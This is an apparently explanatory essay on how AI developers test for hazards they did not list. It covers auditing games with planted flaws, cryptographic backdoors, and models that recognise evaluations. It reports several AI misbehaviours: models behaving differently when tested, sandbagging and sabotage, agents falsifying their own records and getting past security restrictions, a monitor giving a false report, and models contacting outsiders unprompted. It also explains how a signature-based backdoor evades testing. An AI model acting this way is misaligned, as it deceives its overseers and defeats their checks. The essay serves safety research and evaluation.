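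Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. They assume it will shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a dangerous answer about once in sixty attempts, although a team that tried each of its 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen none. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest scores in the test set.

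Jones and colleagues tried this on four models, with queries about making nineteen dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure developers. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about fifty. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by factors in the thousands on average. The researchers acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set.

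The method would help a team with a hazard on its list, because the team could use a few hundred queries to estimate the risk of a harmful output that appears only among millions of users. It doesn't work for an unlisted hazard, because the team has to specify the harmful output before calculating its probability. It also assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones, and that attackers don't adapt when an attempt fails.

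### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure to support that figure by testing alone, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

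Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If engineers have little other evidence, a program that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of doing so for another year. Any much stronger claim needs other evidence, such as an analysis of the program's design.

Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety objective: a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million. Showing that a model meets it would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster. An AI company can run many copies of a model at once, so the number of years is less of an obstacle than it was for aircraft. Checking the results is harder. At two minutes each, three million conversations would take people 100,000 hours to read. Another language model could read them faster, but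 it might miss the same things as the model it was grading. Running more copies today also can't show what a model will do in 2040.

### Backdoors that no test would find

Even an enormous number of tests would miss some hazards. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan-approval program. The company hides a backdoor in the program and sells applicants a way to change their details slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the program always approves them.

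One of their methods uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The dishonest trainer makes the program check the applicant's details for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only submit applications and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that finding a difference this way is computationally infeasible if the signature scheme is secure, and that the method works for any classifier. For such a backdoor, β is practically zero however many tests the bank runs.

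"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves a stronger result, in which a tester who can inspect the whole program and its training data still can't tell whether the program has a backdoor. The proof covers only two fairly simple kinds of model and again assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. To plant the backdoor, the trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

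These proofs apply to some versions of Note B. If the model reads the date in its prompt, there is no secret, and the team can try every date up to 2100. But somebody could keep a secret key until 2040 and then publish text signed with it where the model will read it. No amount of questioning the model beforehand would reveal that backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs concern classifiers, so they don't establish that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a large language model from people who can inspect the weights.

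The proofs show what a malicious trainer could do, but not how likely that is. Training wouldn't produce a signature check by accident, so the chance of this kind of backdoor is at most the chance that somebody with enough access wanted one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a model from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk. The company in the example trained its own model, so it has to decide how far it trusts its staff and suppliers. It could take the random numbers from an independent source and have someone verify the training computation, although verification on that scale would be difficult. A little extra training afterwards might not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

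Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add falsely labelled examples to the training data. Kaneko finds that if a model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with full access to the model can learn it from a similar number, so the attacker cannot teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models of modest size agreed with this.

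However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and nobody would have any for Note B before it activated. Kaneko also doesn't claim that a defender can detect whether a backdoor exists. But the result is useful for the screening record, in which the team planned to check who had access to the training data. People who could change the training code, the random numbers or the weights could hide a trigger more securely, so the team should check them too.

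### When a model recognises the test

A model without a backdoor can still behave differently in tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no ability to recognize tests to nearly matching American models in a few months.

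Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between recognition and changes in behaviour in the open models it studied. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models in its experiments very rarely mentioned being tested, though some may have recognised the tests without saying so.

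Researchers who look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test may be measuring something else. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that the usual detectors respond overwhelmingly to standard benchmark formats. That is a reason not to credit models with much insight into their situation, but it doesn't help evaluators much, because a model that reacts only to format may still behave differently on a benchmark than it does elsewhere.

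Test recognition makes a fault harder to detect only if the model then hides or suppresses the fault. There is some evidence that this happens. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's conclusion that the model might take part in misuse more often in real use than in its tests. The company also gave a more reassuring explanation. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests.

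For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that recognising a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records it examined, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because without the direction a reader can't tell whether to expect the model to behave better or worse after release.

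Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen's study of whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in comparable records of real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Success in the test depended heavily on what the models thought was being tested. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but only 23% of the time when they inferred that they should resist a malicious instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

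Suppose a suite would reveal some fault 80% of the time if the model treated it as real use. The team thinks there is a 60% chance that the format shows the model it is being tested, and that the model would then hide the fault throughout. The suite's chance of detecting the fault is therefore 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. A clean result would lower a 10% chance of the fault to about 7%, compared with about 2% if the model were certain to treat the suite as real use. Repeating the same suite wouldn't help, because the format would show the model again that it is being tested.

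If the steering in Note A is an accidental habit, it is less likely to change when the assistant recognizes a test. But an assistant that guessed the test was about fairness might recommend more fairly than usual. OpenAI warned, according to Infobae, that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A suite can therefore become worse at detecting hazards without anyone changing it, so a clean result for a new model may be weaker evidence than the same result was for an old one.

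### "We could think of nothing else"

The team might defend its list by pointing out that its experts spent weeks looking for other hazards and found none. Kyle Stanford criticizes similar reasoning in science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they could think of no rival that fitted the evidence as well, only for later scientists to produce one. He calls these rivals unconceived alternatives, and concludes that failing to think of one is a poor reason to believe that none exists.

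*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2015) defends this kind of reasoning. It assumes that nobody knows how many rivals a theory has. A long search for rivals is more likely to fail if few exist, and a theory with few rivals is more likely to be right, so a failed search gives the theory some support. The search might also have failed because the problem was too hard for the people searching. That possibility weakens the support without necessarily removing it.

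The two positions are compatible, because searching for hazards is itself a kind of test and the same formula applies. Here β is the chance that the experts would have found a missing hazard. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger need only assume β is above zero, while Stanford's history suggests it is often small. Suppose eight of the company's last ten lists turned out to have missed a serious hazard. If another week of searching would have a 30% chance of finding a missing hazard, then finding nothing in that week lowers the chance that the new list is incomplete from 80% to 74%.

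There are reasons to expect β to be low for AI. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* observes that a model learns from far more varied material than any person does, so it may have abilities that the list's writers wouldn't imagine. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss. Fischhoff and colleagues found that even experienced mechanics greatly underestimated how much a diagram of car faults left out. The team could estimate β better by counting what its old lists missed than by guessing. If its experts all come from one field, someone from a different field may help more than another week of searching.

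### Ruling out hazards without naming them

Sometimes a team can rule out a whole class of harms by showing that the system lacks something all those harms require. A program that can output only chess moves can't help anyone make a weapon, and showing this doesn't require a list of weapons. Such arguments cover unnamed hazards that the tests would probably miss.

Some of these arguments concern what a system can access. Suppose a hundred volunteers try the assistant, and their bank allows it to spend at most $50 for each of them. It can't spend more than $5,000 of their money, whether the cause is steering, a date trigger or a fault that nobody has imagined. It could still persuade a volunteer to spend $300 herself, so the limit covers only harm done through the payment system. Similarly, withdrawing the model by 2032 would prevent harm from every trigger set for a later date, including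 those nobody mentioned, as long as no copies remained in use. But it wouldn't prevent harm before the withdrawal from a trigger set for Tuesdays.

Other arguments concern what a system can do, and these are harder to support because the evidence usually comes from tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of one category of software flaws in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that the model couldn't carry out such attacks would have been wrong.

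A claim that a model can't do something is more convincing when the model also fails at much easier tasks, even after evaluators have tried hard to help it succeed. If the concern is misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at getting the model to perform, but a model acting by itself could use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out. Once a company has rated its model Critical in cybersecurity, as OpenAI has with Astra, it can't argue that the model is too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks, so it has to rely more on limiting access.

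An argument from limited access depends on knowing every route out of the system, and that list may also be incomplete. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents, for instance, got onto the internet. Still, engineers can list a system's connections far more completely than anyone can list the harms it might do. They can also block every connection except the few the system needs, which closes routes nobody thought of. Those few may still allow more than the engineers realise, so they deserve the most thorough tests.

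## How well does open-ended testing find hazards nobody listed?

If the team can't think of a forty-first hazard, it can commission an open-ended audit, in which an auditor searches the assistant for harmful behaviour without being told what to look for. In the earlier example, the team's tests for steering had only an 11% chance of exposing an invented refund policy, mainly because nobody was looking for one. An open-ended audit should do better, and researchers have recently tried to measure how often such audits succeed.

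A human auditor usually begins by talking to the model about many topics. When a reply looks odd, she guesses the cause and tests her guess with further conversations that could show it is wrong. If the company lets her, she also searches the training data or examines the model's internal activity for clues. Then she writes up her findings and includes the conversations that support them.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an AI agent that works in much the same way. In one example, the agent examined a test model's internals, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess. An auditor could use this method to find the steering in Note A without seeing the note.

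Other automated auditors try many situations instead of investigating one model in depth. Anthropic has used one called Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to put the model in. One tells the auditor to play a hospital patient who believes his doctor is poisoning him.
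2. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model under test. It writes the user's messages, invents any tools and the results they return, and can go back and try a different approach.
3. A judge model scores the conversation for deception, self-preservation and other kinds of misbehaviour.
4. People read the most interesting conversations and revise the instructions.

### Hiding a flaw from the auditors

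Researchers need a model with a flaw that they know about and the auditors don't to find out how often audits work. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team looks for it. The proportion of attempts that succeed directly estimates how likely an audit is to find that flaw.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the programs that rate answers in training, even if that meant giving worse answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

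Unlike people, an AI agent can replay the game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's investigator agent won the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first guesses, so the company ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent. Another of its agents, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, discovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read through many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

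Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 flawed models. They trained each one from a Llama model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly promoting itself, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used one of two methods to train in the behaviour, then one of two kinds of further training to stop the model admitting it. An AI agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

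The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many scraps of raw text for the model under test to continue. Tools for examining a model's internals helped less. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flawed models. The hardest group had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it. Its average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

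Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, so an auditor who called every model flawed would have been right every time. Two other experiments included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a small team which of five models were sandbagging. The auditors had a total of 160 working hours for the first phase, after which they had classified only one model correctly. They had missed a sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones, which could have strange but innocent habits meant to mislead them. Taylor and colleagues say their experiment is too small to give a detection rate.

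The auditor did much better in the other experiment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work for Anthropic, such as by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he got all five right.

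The automated auditor's own report and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but left it out when summarising thousands of transcripts. Bowman found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He had an easier task than the people looking for sandbagging, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

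### Who writes the instructions?

An audit isn't fully open-ended if somebody has to tell the auditor where to start. The auditing tool Petri came with 111 seed instructions and 36 scoring dimensions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Most of these reflect somebody's idea of what might go wrong, so together they act as a hazard list. Anthropic said in 2025 that people had to supply the ideas because models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch. Users can also shorten the list by selecting seeds with tags such as "sycophancy", as Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, explains. An audit that used only the sycophancy seeds would be close to an ordinary test for sycophancy.

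Even a long list may contain little that suits a particular product. The coding-agent experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used the twelve of Petri's 181 seeds that fitted best.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured what happens when an auditor relies on such a list. They ran Petri on their flawed models with 106 of its seeds and let their own agent read the results:

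| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's results as well |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 attempts | 37 of 64 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

Petri's seeds mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the models about a third as many questions as the other agents. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. They made much the same mistake as the mechanics who paid too much attention to the causes on their diagram.

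Petri would probably miss the steering in Note A for the same reason. A seed about sabotage gives the auditor no reason to ask for a package holiday. Even if the auditor did, the judge scores conversations one at a time, and the steering is visible only when someone compares pairs of conversations.

What an auditor reads beforehand can also change the same model's scores. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to look for cheating by coding agents. Some auditors also got records of how the same model had behaved in a published test of cheating. With one pair of models, these records raised the average score for cheating from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the increase remained when the auditor got only the abstract of the paper describing the test. With another pair, giving the auditor real software to base its scenarios on lowered the score from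 4.8 to 1.3. The extra records made no difference when the researchers described the cheating in another way, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. Even so, a low score is hard to interpret without knowing what material the auditor had.

Some tests tell auditors what kind of hazard to look for but not the specific one. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers told auditors to look for a preference without saying what it was for, and counted an audit as successful only if the report named the preference, such as one for owls or Fanta. This is a reasonable way to test an audit method, but an auditor who starts with no hint has a harder job.

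Some remedies take fairly little effort. Petri's judge scores conversations for anything that needs attention as well as for specific faults, and Bowman found many incriminating examples by sorting for bizarre behaviour. Companies can also exchange lists of hazards. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own evaluations on each other's public models, partly to avoid blind spots.

Auditors can also start from real use instead of a hazard. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue public coding sessions, and reports that Anthropic did something similar with internal sessions for its Mythos 5 model. Someone still chooses the sessions and what to score them for, but ordinary sessions may lead to situations nobody would have thought to write down.

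### Finding a trigger without guessing it

Most of these auditors would be no use against Note B, because a conversation in 2026 wouldn't set off a trigger for 2040. But one behaviour in AuditBench does have a trigger. The model gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat, but it did far better with a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. If somebody had trained a 2040 trigger into the assistant with example conversations, it might similarly invent users who mention that year.

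*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a public model trained to copy the suspect's internal activity on a small collection of ordinary text. Ordinary text doesn't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the copy never learns it, and any prompt on which the two models differ sharply is suspicious. The auditor doesn't need to know what the trigger is or does, but she does seem to need a prompt that sets off the behaviour, and for Note B nobody can be sure of having one.

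*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that may avoid this problem. A little extra training on a small, fixed set of questions and answers can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method looks more promising for Note B than a test with a false date. So far the evidence comes from controlled settings, and the researchers have not yet compared the method with other kinds of audit. A backdoor that relies on a digital signature might also survive the extra training.

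Auditors can also start from the training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared the effects of training examples with changes in a model's answers to real users' prompts and grouped the ones that matched, without deciding beforehand what to look for. One group was linked to longer answers, and another consisted of contaminated data. If travel advertisements had caused the steering in Note A, this method might group them together, and a person would then have to notice what they had in common.

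### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The success rates above come from flaws that researchers planted, which can't include hazards nobody has imagined. The rates may also be too optimistic about natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes only a small part of a model, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that developed across more of the model. The auditors also know that there is probably something to find. An agent that has to submit ten guesses keeps looking, whereas a person auditing an apparently well-behaved assistant may give up after an afternoon.

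Other differences make planted flaws harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit their flaws. Nobody would have trained the assistant in Note A to hide its accidental steering, so it might mention the airline if an auditor asked it to explain its choice.

Planting a flaw clumsily can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The models had learned to answer with a single word, even when asked for their reasons. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules in fresh copies by a different method, and the new models chatted more normally. One tool for reading a model's internal activity also worked better on them, especially on those that had regained the most general ability. An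 auditor might therefore miss a fault in a damaged model but find the same fault in a model that developed it naturally.

The scoring can also understate what an auditor finds. If the agent in AuditBench discovered a real flaw that the Llama model had from the start, it got no credit, because the flaw wasn't the planted one.

So it is hard to say whether 35.5% is too high or too low for natural flaws. The agent was also Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better. Planted flaws are more useful for comparing audit methods, provided researchers plant them in several ways. For a better estimate, a company could give auditors an old model whose natural fault was discovered only after release. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would be a good choice if OpenAI could find auditors who hadn't heard about it, such as an AI trained only on text from before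 April 2025.

### Flaws that audits have found in real models

Audits do find faults that nobody planted. During Bowman's audit, one of the two harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. The model was an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned extra facts about Anthropic, and nobody had trained it to mislead.

Anthropic also credits its red-teaming agent with finding the "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4, in which conversations drift towards blissful spiritual talk. Probably nobody would have put this on a hazard list, though it isn't obviously harmful. Anthropic doesn't claim that the agent found it before any person did.

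Petri's transcripts include models trying to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic had already studied this behaviour in its exercise with OpenAI, so Petri didn't discover it. But people who read the transcripts noticed circumstances that seemed to affect the behaviour, and tested them one at a time. Models sometimes tried to expose a company that was only dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents they had read explicitly described this as safe. A fixed test that counted reports of real wrongdoing would have missed these attempts.

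Humans made the clearest discovery of an unexpected hazard when Wijk and colleagues caught OpenAI's agents falsifying their records. The investigators had an incident to start from and extensive records to read, which most auditors of a new model don't have.

Open-ended findings can also be easy to dismiss, as OpenAI dismissed its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o. An expert's vague impression looks weak next to a number, even if the number measures the wrong thing.

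These cases don't provide a success rate for finding natural flaws. Calculating one would also require counting the flaws that audits missed, some of which may still be undiscovered.

### What a clean audit does to the odds

Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a flaw of the kind planted in AuditBench. It runs the same agent with ordinary chat, checks all ten guesses and finds that none of them is right. Putting the measured rate of 35.5% into the formula from the previous section gives

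> 0.1 × (1 − 0.355) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.355) ≈ 0.067.

The chance of a flaw has fallen modestly, from 10% to 6.7%. This estimate assumes that the team's checks are reliable, that any flaw in the assistant is about as easy to find as the planted ones, and that the assistant doesn't behave better because it recognises the audit.

The 35.5% success rate is an average over very different behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but it succeeded only once in 16 attempts on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The team therefore can't assume that five clean audits would lower the chance of a flaw to about 1.2%, which would be true only if each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of finding the flaw.

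In the extreme case, the agent would always find the same 35.5% of flaws and never find the rest. The chance would then be 6.7% after five clean audits, the same as after one. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the team would do better to spend the money on a different kind of auditor than on four more runs of the same one.

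## What may a safety report claim about hazards it did not list?

The team can easily describe its forty tests and open-ended audit in its report. Hazards it did not test for are harder to write about. But customers mostly want to know whether the assistant is safe, and that depends on hazards the team never thought of as well as the forty it tested for.

### The completeness premise

A safety case usually gets from individual hazards to the whole system like this:

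1. The company has controlled every hazard it identified.
2. It identified every hazard that matters.
3. The system is therefore safe enough.

Tests for listed hazards support only the claim that those hazards are controlled. The claim that the list is complete, or completeness premise, needs separate evidence. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, and a system can pose such risk through a hazard that nobody listed.

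A safety report can easily fail to support the premise that its list of hazards is complete. Feakins and colleagues give an example of a safety argument whose main claim is that an AI system won't lead to a catastrophe. Under that claim they list two hazardous events, followed by "etc". The first is the model giving out information about weapons of mass destruction, and the second is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They require confidence that the list is complete and relevant. The example includes sample evidence that the company has controlled both events, such as results from filtering the training data, but none that the list is complete. It is only an illustration, but a company that copied it would have the same gap.

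Taken literally, the premise that the report lists every hazard is almost certainly false for any general-purpose AI system. The team can defend a weaker version, that the hazards it missed add little enough risk to keep the total within the company's limit. If the company tolerates a 1% chance of serious harm each year, and the listed hazards together account for 0.4%, the team has to argue, with some evidence, that everything else accounts for at most about 0.6%.

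### Evidence that little is missing

If the team searched for hazards systematically, it can publish its record of the combinations it examined, perhaps 2,000 of the 40,000 in the earlier example. Although that is only 5 per cent, it may include most of the combinations that matter if the team chose well.

The overlap between two independent reviewers' lists can provide a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's 20, the second reviewer seems to find about half of the hazards that exist. The total should then be about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing.

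The estimate's accuracy depends on the reviewers working independently. If both had read the same catalogue of harms, they might have had 14 hazards in common. The estimated total would then be about 21, the same as the number of different hazards they have found, and the list would look complete. Obvious hazards also increase the overlap, because both reviewers will find them. The estimate is therefore probably too low, and it doesn't measure how serious the missing hazards are.

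A falling rate of new finds is also some support. If four weeks of searching produced 14, 8, 3 and then 1 new hazard, a fifth week probably won't produce many. But the rate also falls when people get tired or keep looking in the same places, and it can rise again when the system changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when a security restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past the restriction. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured such failures. The company saw them during limited internal use, paused access, and wrote new evaluations based on them.

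People who monitor real use closely and see only failures that were already on the list have some reason to trust the list, but how much depends on what they monitored. In the same post, published on 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face a week before the post. The break-in happened in an evaluation, not in the internal use that OpenAI was describing, so the statement may well have been true. But a reader who took it to cover all of OpenAI's models would have been badly misled.

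Outsiders have less evidence. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI began publishing reports of unexpected behaviour in September 2026 with six cases. It warned that these were not a comprehensive account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. It had earlier chosen not to disclose that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, partly because the behaviour resembled something it had already reported. Repeats are useful evidence, though leaving them out may be a sensible way to avoid boring readers. If most new incidents are of familiar kinds, few kinds probably remain to be found, but outsiders can't tell whether this is so from a record that omits repeats.

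### Which doubts need an answer?

A team can also support a safety claim by collecting specific reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and removing them one at a time. Safety engineers call this eliminative argument. If the team claims that the assistant doesn't steer users, a critic could produce a conversation in which it does. She could also attack the evidence, perhaps by showing that the program that counted company names missed abbreviations. Or she could accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim, because every test conversation was in English and a third of the users write in Spanish. The team would have to repair the assistant in the first case, but only recount in the second and run more tests in the third.

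A list of defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, can be incomplete in the same way as a list of hazards. Removing nine defeaters out of ten doesn't make the claim 90% likely to be true, because the tenth may be enough to defeat it and there may be an eleventh that nobody has raised.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's 2021 method for writing safety cases, gives doubts a formal place. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining a positive view of the argument, a negative view, and a view of the remaining risk and confidence. The aim is indefeasible confidence, which means roughly that no credible new doubt would overturn the conclusion.

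Any system might have a hazard nobody has thought of, and no discovery could rule that out, so a company that had to remove every doubt before release could never release anything. A workable rule is that the team must answer a doubt if it is specific, has some evidence behind it, and would change the decision if it were true. Note A meets all three conditions. The team can record other doubts as residual, provided it estimates how bad the consequences would be if each were true and someone with the authority to accept the risk does so.

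Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers handle this last step. The company documents everything it did to reduce a risk, and a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on it. Under the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, the owner may stop when a further measure would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. In the invented figures for Note B, withdrawing the model by 2032 costs $50,000 and prevents an expected loss of $90,000, so the owner must do it. The false-date test costs $20,000 and is worth $1,000, so she may decline it. A precaution that cost $100,000 to prevent a $90,000 loss would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but she would probably still have to take it because the cost isn't grossly out of proportion.

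Precautions are open to doubt too. Barrett and colleagues imagine a company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, which work alongside people. The danger is scheming, where the agent secretly pursues its own aims. The safety case includes a claim about taking the agent down. The researchers challenge its timing by asking how long passes between detecting a problem and responding, whether the AI becomes more capable while the claim is still in force, and what happens to code already in robots the company has sold. The last question also applies to Note B. If travel firms have built the assistant into their own products, the company may not be able to remove every copy by 2032.

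The researchers also found that a person or an AI system could attack the assurance process itself. OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale when they tried to falsify the records of their own actions.

### Declaring what the tests assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss three main assumptions for a model that already exists:

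- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which it could cause harm.
- A model that fails their stand-in tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
- They have got the model to show everything it can do.

Barnett and Thiergart add seven assumptions for forecasts about future models. For instance, evaluators often treat a milder ability as an early warning of a dangerous one, which works only if models always acquire the milder ability first, and long enough beforehand for somebody to notice. They think a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor, but they also think nobody can rigorously justify such an assumption in general.

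Barnett and Thiergart think that whether the completeness premise can be justified depends on the kind of danger. To prevent misuse, evaluators have to find every method that malicious people would find. That is difficult if those people work for a government, but evaluators can hire experts with similar knowledge. With an AI system that acts by itself, evaluators have to find every method the system might find, and it may find some that no person would. Barnett and Thiergart consider the premise much harder to justify in this case for existing models, and not feasible to justify for future ones.

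Under their proposal, independent experts would review the assumptions, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Developers could withhold details that might give attackers ideas. They should keep running evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, but shouldn't infer anything about the model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so the proposal would probably stop the development of the most advanced models if regulators adopted it in full. A less drastic version could require companies to declare their assumptions without requiring them to stop development when they can't justify them. A company would then have to publish a sentence such as "we assume that no serious hazard is missing from this list", which would take almost no effort and would let readers judge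 how plausible the assumption was.

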